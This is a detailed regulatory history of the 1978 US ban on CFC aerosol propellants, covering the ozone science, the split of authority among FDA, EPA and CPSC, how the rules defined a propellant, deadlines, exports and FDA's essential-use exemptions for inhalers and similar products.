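# Essential-Use Exemptions and Product Definitions in the 1978 US Ban on CFC Aerosol Propellants

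## Spray cans, ozone and the powers of three agencies, 1974–1977

On 17 March 1978 two US agencies published rules against using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as propellants, the gases that push products out of spray cans. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine only. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which lets the EPA restrict chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk. A third agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), took part in the programme. All three feared that CFCs were destroying ozone in the stratosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light before it reaches the ground.

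In its rule, each of the two agencies exempted aerosol products in which it judged the CFC essential, such as certain asthma inhalers. The legal definition of "propellant" also left other uses of the same chemicals, such as in refrigerators, outside the ban. The problem of banning something while keeping the uses people need has since come up in other chemical laws and in proposals to prohibit some kinds of artificial intelligence development. Both rules appear in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*, a folder of White House staff files. Each has a preamble, in which the agency explains the rule and replies to public comments. The preambles are the best record of what the agencies knew and whom they had to answer.

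### How a spray can works

A spray can holds a product, such as hair spray, under pressure together with its propellant. The usual design relied on a gas that turns liquid at a few atmospheres. CFC-12 (dichlorodifluoromethane, CCl₂F₂) boils at about −30 °C in the open air, but in a sealed can at room temperature most of it stays liquid, and the vapour above presses down on the liquid. When the user opens the valve, that pressure drives the mixture up a tube and out of the nozzle. Some of the remaining liquid propellant then boils and restores the pressure, so a nearly empty can sprays about as well as a full one. Propellant that leaves the nozzle as a liquid boils at once and breaks the product into fine droplets.

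Fillers, the firms that load the cans, commonly mixed CFC-12 with CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane, CCl₃F). CFC-11 boils at about 24 °C, so it adds little pressure, and a filler could soften the spray by using more of it. EPA wrote in its preamble that manufacturers liked CFCs because they are nonflammable, dissolve other ingredients well and give a fine spray.

EPA estimated that spray cans took about half of the CFCs American firms made in 1975, and CPSC estimated in 1977 that ending their use in sprays would cut the country's CFC emissions by about 60 percent. The second share is probably higher because all the CFC in a spray can escapes into the air soon after someone buys the can, whereas the CFC in a refrigerator can stay sealed in for years.

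Several substitutes were already on the shelves. Hydrocarbons such as propane and butane also liquefy under modest pressure, so they work the same way as CFCs. They cost less but are flammable. Some manufacturers reduced the flammability by adding methylene chloride, a solvent that causes mutations in laboratory tests, and FDA was waiting for the results of cancer studies by Dow Chemical and the National Cancer Institute. Compressed gases such as carbon dioxide do not burn, but industry associations told FDA that they gave a poorer spray. The simplest alternative was a product with no propellant, such as a finger pump for hair spray, a stick for deodorant, or a liquid, wick or powder. The supply of pumps was limited, however. Commenters estimated that manufacturers made about 300 million a year and could possibly double output each year, while yearly sales of aerosol cans of all kinds were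 2.4 billion.

Industry preferred to replace CFCs with two close chemical relatives, hydrochlorofluorocarbons 22 and 142b, which keep some hydrogen in the molecule. Both caused mutations in the Ames test, a screening test on bacteria, and DuPont and Allied Chemical, the main producers, advised against using either in consumer sprays until further studies showed them to be safe. Some firms asked FDA to delay the ban until December 1980 so that the studies could finish. FDA refused because adequate pumps and other nonaerosol products existed whatever the studies found. Others worried that a substitute might turn out worse than the CFC. FDA replied that manufacturers had to show that any product they sold was safe, and that it would not keep a known hazard on the market just because the hazards of its replacements were still partly unknown.

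Consumers had begun to switch away from CFC aerosols before any ban took effect. In March 1978, EPA estimated that CFCs propelled about a fifth of all aerosol products, down from half five years earlier.

### The ozone hypothesis and the estimates

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs threatened the ozone layer because of the same stability that made them safe to handle. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the molecules down, so they last for decades and slowly mix upward into the stratosphere. There, short-wave ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). This releases the chlorine to react again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules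 before it ends up in a less reactive compound. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, and skin cancer would become more common.

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government, accepted the main claim in September 1976. Its two reports, one from a panel on atmospheric chemistry and one from a committee on the effects, projected that ozone would eventually settle about 7 percent lower if releases continued at the pace of the mid-1970s. That loss would take many decades to develop, and nobody had yet measured any. The committee also recommended waiting up to two years before regulating, so that new measurements could narrow the uncertainties. Firms that wanted more time relied on that recommendation.

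The estimate rose in 1977, when a workshop and assessment by the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) gave a range of 10.8 to 16.5 percent for continued release of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1975 rate. FDA described this as roughly twice the Academy's figure. The estimate rose because a laboratory measurement had shown that the reaction between the hydroperoxyl radical and nitric oxide (HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂) was much faster than chemists had assumed. The reaction produces hydroxyl, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, a compound that does not itself destroy ozone. Each tonne of CFC therefore destroyed more ozone in the calculations than before.

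The figures of 10.8 and 16.5 percent show the spread between the results of different modelling groups, all of which used much the same chemistry, and are not a margin of error. When NASA applied the Academy's method for combining uncertainties, the range widened to roughly 4 to 30 percent. Errors in the reaction rates alone could make the answer too high by a factor of 2.8 or too low by a factor of 1.8. The models were also one-dimensional. They treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and averaged over latitude and season, and NASA allowed a factor of at least 1.7 for the resulting errors.

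In the preamble held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, FDA also responded to other criticisms. A manufacturer pointed out that one satellite had recorded about four times as much ozone at 50 km as the models gave. Citing NASA's report, FDA replied that so little of the total ozone lies at that height that the error hardly affected the estimate of depletion. Another comment argued that the loss would repair itself, because light that passes through thinned ozone makes new ozone lower down. FDA agreed that this happens but said that the models already included it and still gave a net loss of 10.8 to 16.5 percent. The poor match between the models and measurements of chlorine monoxide was harder to dismiss. In a December 1977 update, the Academy said that the quantitative predictions called for reasonable caution until someone explained the mismatch. It described the field's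 recent history as a run of upheavals and suggested that the next ones could not be foreseen.

Most specialists accepted the mechanism by which CFCs deplete ozone, but the estimate of ozone loss had doubled in about a year. The agencies' estimates of harm were even rougher. FDA relied mainly on nonmelanoma skin cancer, which is common and usually curable, and said that a projection uncertain by a factor of two to four could still show whether the harm was important or trivial. It also expected effects on crops, animals and climate but could not quantify them. Both agencies mentioned that CFCs, which absorb infrared radiation, might warm the Earth.

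### Which agency governed which can

No single agency had power over every spray can, because Congress had divided authority over consumer products by type and aerosols fell into several types. According to CPSC, FDA had authority over about 85 percent of all products with CFC propellants, because most of those cans held something that people sprayed on their hair or skin.

| Agency | Cans it governed | Step on labels in 1977 |
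|---|---|---|
| FDA | Cosmetics (deodorants, antiperspirants, hair sprays, colognes), foods, drugs, medical devices and animal products | Ozone warning; final rule 29 April, in force 31 October |
| EPA | Pesticides and industrial products | Order in April to name the CFC on every pesticide label |
| CPSC | Household cleaners, air fresheners and similar products | Ozone warning; final rule 24 August, in force February 1978 |

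CPSC had to determine the limits of its own authority first, and it did so in 1975 while handling complaints that mostly had nothing to do with ozone. The PAM Club had petitioned for a ban on Pam, an aerosol cooking lubricant that it linked to the deaths of teenagers who had deliberately inhaled the spray. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, had asked in November 1973 for a broad investigation of aerosol hazards. In two 3–2 votes, announced that summer, the Commission decided that it had authority over the mechanical hazards of all household aerosol containers except pesticide packaging, but not over the propellants in foods, drugs, cosmetics or pesticides. It could therefore act if a can of hair spray exploded, but it could not regulate the gas inside. Pam counted as a food, so the club's petition failed.

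The ozone question also reached the Commission through a petition. On 20 November 1974, the year of the Molina and Rowland paper, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned CPSC to ban fluorocarbon propellants in aerosols. The Commission denied the petition in July 1975, again by three votes to two, following a federal task force's advice to wait for the Academy's study. The denial was "without prejudice", so NRDC could petition again.

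### Why TSCA left most cans to FDA

Congress passed TSCA in October 1976, a few weeks after the Academy reported. The law applied to chemicals directly, but it kept part of the old division by product. Its definition of "chemical substance" excludes, among other things, any food, food additive, drug, cosmetic or medical device when a firm makes, processes or distributes it for use as one. These terms have the same meanings as in the food and drug law, under which a component of a cosmetic is itself a cosmetic. TSCA therefore does not cover a CFC made for use in hair spray, though it does cover the same gas in an industrial lubricant.

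EPA at first read TSCA's exclusion of foods, drugs and cosmetics narrowly. It proposed to ban making CFCs for any aerosol propellant use it had not found essential, which would have covered aerosols regulated by FDA as well as those regulated by EPA. Chemical companies objected that TSCA does not cover every use of a substance when some of its uses are in food, drugs or cosmetics. EPA largely agreed and left those uses out of its final rule. The exclusion is the main reason the 1978 ban came as two rules under two statutes, each with its own list of exemptions.

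EPA could have regulated the remaining cans under the Clean Air Act or the federal pesticide law, and TSCA required it to explain why it did not. EPA found that using TSCA better served the public interest. TSCA also let one rule cover the household products under CPSC's jurisdiction.

### From the first notices to the joint proposal

FDA was the first agency to act. On 26 November 1976 it published a proposal to require warning statements on cans with CFC propellants, and a notice that it intended to propose a ban and was requesting information. It had already concluded that nonessential uses had to be phased out, and the notice gave manufacturers a chance to argue that their products were essential.

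CPSC soon changed its mind. By early 1977 it had granted the NRDC petition and announced that certain fluorocarbon propellants appeared to present an unreasonable risk to consumers. It added that no feasible safety standard could protect the public, which makes sense because the hazard came from the normal use of cans that worked properly. The Commission told its staff to draft a ban on consumer aerosols containing CFC-11, CFC-12 and similar compounds. EPA was due to propose its own rule by 26 April 1977, and the Commission said it might end its proceeding if that rule made a separate CPSC ban unnecessary. It did end the ban proceeding for that reason, but it went on to issue its own label rule.

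The label rules came first because they were quick to carry out. Manufacturers only had to add a line of print, and the three agencies wanted shoppers to cut back voluntarily while the compulsory phaseout went through. It is hard to say how much the labels reduced sales. Manufacturers reported that sales of CFC propellants had fallen by about 40 percent over two to three years, but much of that decline must have come before FDA's warning took effect in October 1977. FDA credited most of the decline to news coverage of ozone and to industry's advertising of its new products.

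The agencies proposed the ban itself in May 1977, and FDA and EPA published their texts in the Federal Register on the 13th. According to CPSC, the proposal would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol containers sold in the country each year, or roughly 800 million to 1.2 billion cans. Most of the rest already used other propellants. The timetable followed the gas down the supply chain:

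- from 15 October 1978, no company could make CFCs for aerosol products;
- from 15 December 1978, no company could fill aerosol products with them;
- from 15 April 1979, no company could introduce such a product into interstate commerce, though shops could sell what they already had.

The proposal exempted a few uses, including asthma inhalers, a mine safety warning device and some flying-insect sprays. The agencies expected consumers to save money because cans without CFCs sold for less. The proposal did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning or other nonpropellant uses, for which FDA and EPA said they would propose rules the following year.

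CPSC left the proposal for household products to EPA because TSCA gave EPA broad authority over aerosols. Later accounts tend to blur the agencies' roles. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), for example, credits all three agencies with the ban of March 1978. CPSC helped plan the ban and wrote a labeling rule, but FDA and EPA issued the prohibitions.

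### The objection from scientific uncertainty

FDA received about 70 submissions on its proposal and counted 34 of them as general comments on the ban. Of these, 27 supported the ban and 7 opposed it, with some of the opposition coming from people who knew the chemistry. The American Medical Association passed a resolution commending the government's efforts.

The American Chemical Society made the most considered objection. It agreed with the aim of protecting the public from unreasonable risk, but said the proposal was the first regulation to rest on "unverified scientific projection", which it called "a very dangerous precedent". It argued that scientists were about to make the measurements that would test the models, and that until then an agency "should not respond to every prediction". A delay of a year or two, it said, would have a very limited effect on ozone. The Society also wanted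 the rule to include a timely review, so that the ban would not continue automatically if the prediction failed. Individual chemists did see cause for concern, apparently more about climate, farming and ecosystems than about skin cancer.

FDA conceded much of this in its reply, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder. It agreed that models need experimental tests and that acting on every prediction of ozone loss would be wrong. But it said that government, academic and industry scientists had examined these models closely and that experiments had confirmed several of their components. Full verification was difficult, and nobody could say when it would come. FDA also took the skin cancer risk more seriously than the Society's members seemed to, and suggested that this explained part of the disagreement. It was blunter about the law, writing that the agency "need not wait for actual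 injury to occur before acting". It did not dispute that the rule set a precedent.

FDA rejected the request for a built-in review. It promised to stay or withdraw the rule promptly if research gave it reason to, and noted that anyone could petition for that at any time. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 also required regular reports on the stratosphere, and the agencies would have to keep following the science for their coming work on nonpropellant uses. A fixed review date, however, would arguably have put the burden on the agency rather than on whoever wanted the rule withdrawn.

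Other commenters asked for delays of between six months and three years. Several wanted to wait until instruments showed ozone falling. FDA thought ozone trends were worth monitoring but that monitoring could not be relied on to protect the public, because natural swings in ozone make a small trend hard to detect. Monitoring is also inadequate protection because CFCs persist for decades and go on destroying ozone long after anyone detects the damage and stops releasing them. FDA told commenters who cited the Academy committee's two-year wait that the ban's dates already allowed for it, since the committee had reported in September 1976 and the first prohibition would take effect after September 1978. New findings could still stop the ban in the meantime.

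The objectors' best argument was that a short delay would do little harm, and FDA never quite refuted it with numbers. FDA answered that more research might raise as many questions as it settled, as recent research had, and that people would bear a greater risk during the wait. It also argued that a gradual phaseout, limited to nonessential propellant uses, was appropriate given the scientific uncertainty. The exemptions were therefore part of the case for acting early. If the models had turned out to be badly wrong, consumers would have lost the convenience of some aerosol hair sprays and deodorants, but patients with asthma would still have had their inhalers.

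## What the March 1978 rules prohibited

FDA and EPA published their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of regulations, on 17 March 1978. FDA's rule starts on page 11301 and EPA's on page 11318. The agencies wanted the same result, but FDA banned pressurized cans containing a CFC propellant, while EPA banned making, processing and distributing the gas for that use. FDA put its ban in section 2.125 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 2.125). EPA put its ban in a new Part 762 of title 40, which it has since removed.

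FDA's preamble, which the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library holds together with EPA's, supports the conclusion that CPSC issued no prohibition of its own. The only CPSC rule in its opening list of related government actions is the one on warning labels. Within months, however, less precise accounts credited FDA, EPA and CPSC together. EPA's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) said that all three had "ordered" the phaseout, and *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*, a 1978 news item in *Chemical & Engineering News*, credits all three with the schedule. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), a later rule on CFC products, also says that the three agencies acted on 17 March 1978, but the two Federal Register pages it cites are the opening pages of EPA's and FDA's rules. The confusion is understandable, since CPSC joined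 the other two agencies in holding public meetings on CFCs in October 1977 and February 1978.

### The gas, the container and the propellant

Both rules use the legal name "fully halogenated chlorofluoroalkane". EPA explained it as any molecule that "has only chlorine, fluorine, and carbon atoms" and no double or triple bond between carbons. "Fully halogenated" means that chlorine and fluorine have replaced every hydrogen atom, and "alkane" means that the carbon atoms are joined only by single bonds.

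Whether the rules covered a gas depended only on its chemical formula, not on any estimate of how much ozone it destroyed. They covered CFC-11, CFC-12 and several close relatives. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons 22 and 142b were outside both rules because they contain hydrogen. Carbon tetrachloride, which contains chlorine but no fluorine, was also outside them, although by 1993 EPA counted it among the chemicals that deplete ozone.

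The rest of the definition depends on what the gas is used for. FDA defined a propellant as "a liquefied or compressed gas" used "in whole or in part" to expel "a liquid or solid material different from the propellant". EPA defined it as "a gas which is used to expel different material from a container". Under either definition, the CFC-12 in a refrigerator is not a propellant because it does not expel anything. FDA likewise told six commenters that the rule did not affect makers of polystyrene foam sheet, who used CFCs to blow bubbles in the plastic.

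FDA's ban applied to propellants in a "self-pressurized container", a term FDA did not define. The term ordinarily means a container whose contents supply the pressure that empties it, unlike a pump bottle, where the user's finger does.

EPA gave two examples of how its definition of a propellant worked. If a filler uses CFC-12 to expel CFC-113, a solvent, only the CFC-12 is a propellant. A can that holds only CFC-12, for use as a chiller, contains no propellant because there is no "different material" to expel. EPA concluded that the rule did not cover a CFC used as a product's active ingredient, and it deferred such uses to the second phase of its investigation, on nonpropellant uses. EPA later called the definition "narrow" because it had left some pressurized dispensers outside the ban.

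FDA also wrote one exception into its definition of a propellant, which "does not include the use of a chlorofluorocarbon as an aerating agent" for foamed or sprayed food. An aerating agent expands as the food leaves the nozzle and fills it with bubbles. Because the gas also pushes the food out, FDA amended its food-additive rule for one such gas, chloropentafluoroethane (CFC-115), to allow it on condition of "any propellant effect being incidental and no more than is minimally necessary". Foods with this gas stayed legal without anyone having to show that the gas was needed.

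### Products at the edge of the definition

Several manufacturers and users wrote to FDA about products that fitted the proposed definition badly. One commenter asked FDA to declare a self-powered atomizer essential. Doctors used the device to spray anaesthetic into the larynx and windpipe before inserting a breathing tube. The commenter submitted only a picture and a description, and FDA refused the request.

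However, the atomizer led FDA to close a gap in its definition of a propellant. The proposal had defined a propellant as a gas that expelled material "from a self-pressurized container". The atomizer held its CFC and the anaesthetic in separate containers, and the gas reached the anaesthetic only when the user joined them. A manufacturer could have argued that the anaesthetic was not coming out of a self-pressurized container. FDA replied that it had never meant to leave such devices out, and that an exemption might lead firms to develop new products in this form. A firm could have sold a hair spray with a screw-on CFC cartridge, for example. FDA changed the definition to cover material expelled "from the same self-pressurized container or from a separate container", and explained that the ban would then apply to the container holding the gas.

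Sprays that relieve muscle pain by chilling the skin were harder to classify. The CFC in them boils on the skin and takes heat with it, so the propellant is also the treatment. Commenters asked FDA to exempt five of these products, on the grounds that the CFC was an active ingredient, that no other propellant would cool in the same way and that the amounts released were not substantial. The five differed in what else was in the can:

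| Contents | FDA's ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CFC only (three products) | Outside the ban | The CFC expels no other material |
| 83 percent CFC-114, 17 percent ethyl chloride | Outside the ban | The ethyl chloride does not need the CFC to get out |
| Two CFCs with menthol, methyl salicylate, camphor and isopropyl alcohol | Inside the ban | The CFCs expel the other ingredients |

FDA's ruling on pure CFC followed from the wording of the definition, but it is less clear that it matched EPA's reading. If one of those products had mixed two CFCs, one of them would have counted as a propellant under EPA's example of CFC-12 expelling CFC-113. FDA did not address that possibility. It considered it sufficient that the contents were all CFC and that the maker did not intend any of it as a propellant.

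The ethyl chloride ruling is the weakest of the three. Ethyl chloride boils at about 12 °C, so in a warm room it will leave a can under its own pressure. But CFC-114 boils at about 4 °C and made up most of the mixture, so it must have supplied most of the pressure and would seem to have expelled the contents at least "in part". FDA answered that the manufacturer had included the CFC as an active ingredient, not to expel the ethyl chloride. FDA was in effect asking whether the product needed the CFC as a propellant, a test that is not in its definition.

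FDA had no doubt that the CFCs in the menthol spray were propellants, because they expelled the other ingredients even though they also had a cooling effect. FDA pointed out that many propellants have a second function. If a second function took a gas out of the rule, many products might escape and many more manufacturers would claim that theirs did. Since FDA regulated most of the aerosols on the market, a narrow or uncertain definition could have seriously weakened the programme. FDA gave the same answer about a protective hand lotion for dentists, in which the CFC was both the propellant and the solvent for the active ingredients.

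FDA was worried because CFCs are good solvents and cool whatever they boil on, so the maker of almost any CFC spray could have claimed a second use for the gas. The resulting rule left cans of pure CFC on sale, even though they released more of the gas than menthol sprays of the same size. FDA accepted this for the time being and warned that the exempt sprays would be subject to any later rule on nonpropellant uses.

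The maker of the menthol spray could still try to prove that its use was essential, but FDA thought the maker had not come close to doing so. Nobody had reviewed the product for safety and effectiveness, one submission indicated that it could be sold as a liquid concentrate, and the only evidence that the aerosol worked better was anecdotal.

### How FDA made the cans illegal

Paragraph (c) of section 2.125, which FDA issued in 1978, declared any food, drug, device or cosmetic in a self-pressurized container with a CFC propellant "adulterated and/or misbranded in violation of the act". It did not specify which term applied to a given product. The food and drug law forbids shipping adulterated or misbranded goods of these kinds between states, and FDA can ask a court to seize them or order the firm to stop. The law has no clause about the upper atmosphere, and the two terms usually describe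 a contaminated product or a false label, but FDA applied them to products with nothing wrong except the propellant.

To support this, FDA put its findings on ozone, skin cancer and climate into the regulation itself, so that they would be part of the code and not only the preamble. It also cited as authority both the food and drug law and the National Environmental Policy Act, which tells federal agencies to take environmental effects into account. FDA added short sections to its rules on food, human drugs, animal products, cosmetics and devices that direct readers to the ban. The sections on human drugs and devices say that CFC propellants are "generally" prohibited, except as section 2.125 provides. The sections on food and cosmetics have no such qualification.

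FDA also declared that every drug with a CFC propellant was a "new drug," however long it had been on the market. A new drug needs an approved application before it can be sold, whereas a drug that experts already recognize as safe and effective can be sold without FDA's approval. To stay legal, a drug with a CFC propellant therefore needed both an approved application and a place on FDA's list of essential uses.

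The rules set different paperwork deadlines for different manufacturers. A firm whose exempted product had never needed approval, such as the maker of certain inhalers or contraceptive foams, had to apply for it by 15 June 1978. After one commenter called a full application excessive for products of known safety, FDA agreed to accept an abbreviated one, but it wanted complete manufacturing information because the delivery system was unusual. A firm with an approved drug that was not on the exemption list had until 1 October 1978 either to submit a new formula without CFCs or to ask FDA to withdraw the approval and waive its right to a hearing. If it did neither, FDA would start withdrawal proceedings. Sponsors of drugs still in trials had until 15 December 1978 to remove the CFC, petition for an exemption or ask to continue testing. FDA added the last option after a commenter noticed that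 the proposal would have stopped all trials on that date, even those meant to show that a product was essential.

### How EPA controlled the gas

TSCA let EPA regulate the gas itself, further up the supply chain than FDA could act. EPA's October press release lists only five American producers of bulk CFCs: Allied Chemical, DuPont, Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, Pennwalt and Racon.

In its preamble, which follows FDA's in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, EPA explained why it had not chosen a milder measure. It did not think warning labels would cut emissions enough, and if some consumers kept buying CFC sprays, everyone would bear the resulting risk, including those who had stopped. FDA responded similarly to a commenter who suggested a federal tax on CFC aerosols. It doubted that a tax would reduce sales enough, noted that Congress would have to pass it, and argued that people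 willing to pay more should not decide how much risk everyone else had to bear.

TSCA's exclusion of foods, drugs, cosmetics and devices was difficult for EPA to apply because producers made all propellant CFCs the same way, and testing a tank of CFC-12 could not show whether it would end up in hair spray or furniture polish. EPA decided that TSCA's coverage depended on the maker's intended use and put the burden of proof on the maker. If a company produced CFCs for both kinds of product, EPA would presume that TSCA applied unless the company could clearly show otherwise. EPA thought this fair because most of the CFC made after October 1978 would go into refrigeration and other uses outside FDA's jurisdiction.

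EPA required any company that made CFCs for propellant use to collect signed statements from all its customers, so that it would be easier to check what buyers intended to do with the gas. Each customer had to declare that it was buying the gas either for a propellant use that EPA or FDA permitted or for a non-propellant purpose. These producers and the fillers of EPA-regulated aerosols also had to send EPA signed reports in March of 1980, 1981 and 1982. The producers listed the customers who had bought CFCs for propellant use and the quantities, and the fillers listed their suppliers and how much they had used for each kind of product. EPA wanted to compare the two sets of reports and send inspectors to the most likely violators. It also hoped that having to sign would keep senior managers aware of the ban.

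The final rule banned the processing of CFCs for use in pesticides, which the proposal had not done. A CFC intended for an inhaler is outside TSCA from the start, but EPA concluded that a pesticide propellant was subject to TSCA until a filler mixed it with the active ingredient, and only then came under the pesticide law. EPA supported this reading with a remark by Senator Allen in the floor debate on TSCA that a chemical could be subject first to one law and then to the other. EPA expected little practical change, since it had already proposed to ban the manufacture of CFCs for pesticides, but the new wording let its inspectors act against the fillers.

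The rule also limited state regulation. Once EPA regulates a chemical in this way, TSCA allows a state to adopt identical requirements, carry out other federal laws or prohibit the chemical's use, but not to set different requirements.

### The deadlines and the stock on the shelves

Both agencies kept the dates they had proposed in May 1977, though the dates no longer applied to the same things. FDA wrote that it had worked with the other agencies to arrive at "uniform effective dates", but the two agencies' final rules have only one date in common.

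| Date | EPA's rule | FDA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 1978 | Producers stop making CFCs for propellant use | |
| 15 December 1978 | Fillers stop using them, suppliers stop distributing the bulk gas for that use, and imports end | Manufacturers stop making and packing the products |
| 15 April 1979 | | Companies stop introducing finished products into interstate commerce |

In October 1978 EPA told the public that producers could no longer make CFCs for most aerosol products. Under its own rule, this was true only of CFCs for the aerosols that EPA regulated. EPA had dropped its ban on making CFCs for cosmetics and other FDA products, and FDA's rule applied to finished goods. A producer that could prove where its CFCs were going could apparently have supplied hair spray fillers for another two months. EPA insisted that there was no regulatory gap, since food and drug law would cover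 any CFCs that TSCA did not. EPA was right about which law applied, but the dates in the two agencies' rules differed.

EPA had proposed to ban the distribution of finished aerosols but dropped this from the final rule because it considered that controls on the gas itself would remove the risk. A firm could therefore still ship an industrial spray after April 1979 if it had filled it in November 1978. The same press release gave the April deadline for all the products, without making this distinction.

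FDA's rule applied to products "initially introduced" into interstate commerce from 15 April 1979, so it did not cover cans that had already been shipped across state lines. EPA told consumers that products already on the shelf or in commercial distribution could be sold until they ran out. *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins* is too broad in saying that all interstate shipment of existing products had to cease.

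EPA had to set a separate date for imports because TSCA counts importing a chemical as manufacturing it. On a strict reading, imports of foreign aerosols would have had to stop in October, while American fillers could continue until December with propellant they had already bought. EPA moved the import deadline to December to treat the two alike. It also made clear that the ban would then cover imports in any form, saying that companies could otherwise have mass-produced the banned aerosols abroad and imported them.

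Many supporters of the ban told FDA that the schedule allowed too much time, while industry wanted more. EPA defended waiting about a year and a half after the proposal as a way to reduce the cost. FDA's economists estimated that an 18-month phaseout would eliminate about 1,700 jobs, mainly at firms that filled cans or made valves and containers, and create some jobs making nonaerosol products. FDA expected most of the economic cost to fall on the companies that marketed the sprays, but expected competition to suffer mainly among the fillers. Some fillers were small contractors that would struggle to raise money for hydrocarbon equipment. FDA conceded that a few might close, but it could not tell whether a longer phaseout would save them.

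### The dispute over exports

CFCs sprayed from American cans in Europe reach the same stratosphere as those sprayed at home, but the laws treat exports more leniently than domestic sales. Under the food and drug law, an exported product does not count as adulterated or misbranded if it meets the foreign buyer's specifications, is legal in the buyer's country and satisfies a few other conditions. TSCA likewise exempts exports, unless EPA finds that they create an unreasonable risk within the United States.

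In May 1977 FDA suggested that TSCA would apply to an exported cosmetic if the food and drug law did not. Industry commenters objected that TSCA excludes cosmetics, foods and drugs whatever their destination, and one asked FDA to withdraw the statement. FDA declined to take a final position and left the question to EPA. EPA agreed with part of the objection, then changed its rule so that it no longer had to decide the question.

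Other commenters questioned EPA's evidence that exports threatened Americans. EPA answered that CFC emissions anywhere in the world deplete the ozone layer over the United States and harm people there. It therefore found that aerosols made in the country for export also posed an unreasonable risk. This reasoning seems sound because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. The objection that American exports were a small part of the total applied equally to any single use.

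But EPA did not use its finding as fully as it could have. It prohibited fillers from putting CFCs into aerosols for export after 15 December 1978, with the same exceptions as for domestic aerosols. It did not ban the export of finished cans or restrict the production of bulk CFC for sale abroad. According to EPA, foreign buyers bought little bulk CFC for propellants compared with what they bought for refrigeration and other uses the rule did not cover.

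EPA's ban on filling aerosols for export did not cover cosmetics and other products under FDA's law, because they fell under one of the exceptions. FDA's ban worked by declaring products adulterated or misbranded, and the export clause removes that designation. On the face of the two rules, an American firm could have gone on filling CFC hair spray for a country that still allowed it. When a commenter asked FDA to stop American companies' overseas subsidiaries from making CFC aerosols, the agency replied that it could not.

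Some commenters argued that the United States should wait, because most other countries had not begun to regulate. FDA cited an April 1977 meeting at which officials from 13 of the leading producers and users of CFCs had agreed that ozone depletion was serious. It acknowledged that falling American sales had done little to reduce world production, but argued that other countries were more likely to act if the United States cut its output first. EPA reserved the right to revisit bulk exports, under TSCA or the Clean Air Act, if it found that growing amounts of American CFCs were going abroad to fill spray cans.

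## FDA's test for essential health products and its decisions in 1978

FDA allowed a CFC spray to stay on the market if its maker could show that it gave the public a benefit nothing else could. In the preamble to its March 1978 rule, FDA answered requests to exempt more than a dozen kinds of product and declared only one essential, an inhaler for migraine.

### The three requirements

FDA set out its test in paragraph (f) of section 2.125, which is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder. Anyone who wanted an exemption had to make "an adequate showing" of three things:

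1. There are no technically feasible alternatives to using a CFC in the product.
2. The product provides a substantial health, environmental or other public benefit that people could not obtain without the CFC.
3. The use releases no significant amount of CFCs, or the release is warranted by what would follow if FDA did not permit the use.

A product had to meet all three requirements. To meet the one about release, a maker could show either that the amount was small or that it was justified, but still had to show that no alternative existed and that the benefit depended on the CFC. The requirements also overlapped. If people could not get a substantial benefit any other way, forbidding the product would have serious consequences, so the release would nearly always look warranted.

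Any person could petition FDA to add a use to the essential-use list in paragraph (e), under the same general procedure that let opponents ask FDA to withdraw the ban. The burden of proof was on the petitioner, so FDA did not have to prove that a substitute existed. The list covers kinds of product rather than brands, so one firm's evidence could also help its competitors. Most of the requests FDA decided in 1978 came as comments on the May 1977 proposal, which contained the same test. FDA told several unsuccessful commenters that they could still petition with better evidence.

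FDA did not quantify a "significant" release or say how much more an alternative could cost before it stopped being feasible. In *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential Use Determinations* (1999), a proposal to replace the 1978 test, FDA suggested that a prohibitively high cost might count as a technical barrier. The 1978 rule also set no date for a listed use to expire or be reviewed.

### The five uses on the first list

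Paragraph (e) named five uses when FDA issued it:

| Listed use | Purpose | What the CFC contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Metered-dose steroids for nasal inhalation | Reduce inflammation in the nose | Measured dose of fine spray |
| Metered-dose steroids for oral inhalation | Reduce inflammation in the airways, as in asthma | Measured dose that reaches the lungs |
| Metered-dose adrenergic bronchodilators for oral inhalation | Open the airways during an asthma attack | Measured dose that acts within minutes |
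| Contraceptive vaginal foams | Prevent pregnancy | Probably the foam itself |
| Metered-dose ergotamine tartrate for oral inhalation | Treat a migraine attack | Relief as fast as an injection |

The May 1977 proposal had also listed five uses. FDA dropped one, a spray for laboratory slides, and added ergotamine. It kept the other four without restating its reasons. FDA had given its general view of inhalers in its April 1977 rule on warning labels, where it accepted that CFCs were important for giving effective measured doses of inhaled medicine in certain diseases. It repeated this when it added ergotamine.

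A metered-dose inhaler (MDI) is meant to release the same amount of drug at every press. Its valve contains a small chamber that fills with liquid from the canister. As the user starts to press, the valve seals the chamber off from the rest of the liquid, and pressing further releases the chamber's contents. The propellant then boils away and leaves particles small enough to breathe in. In *Cold, Cough, Allergy, Bronchodilator, and Antiasthmatic Drug Products for Over-The-Counter Human Use* (1995), a proposed rule on nonprescription asthma medicines, FDA explained that inhaled drugs act faster than swallowed ones and often have few side effects, and that patients can inhale drugs that the gut would break down.

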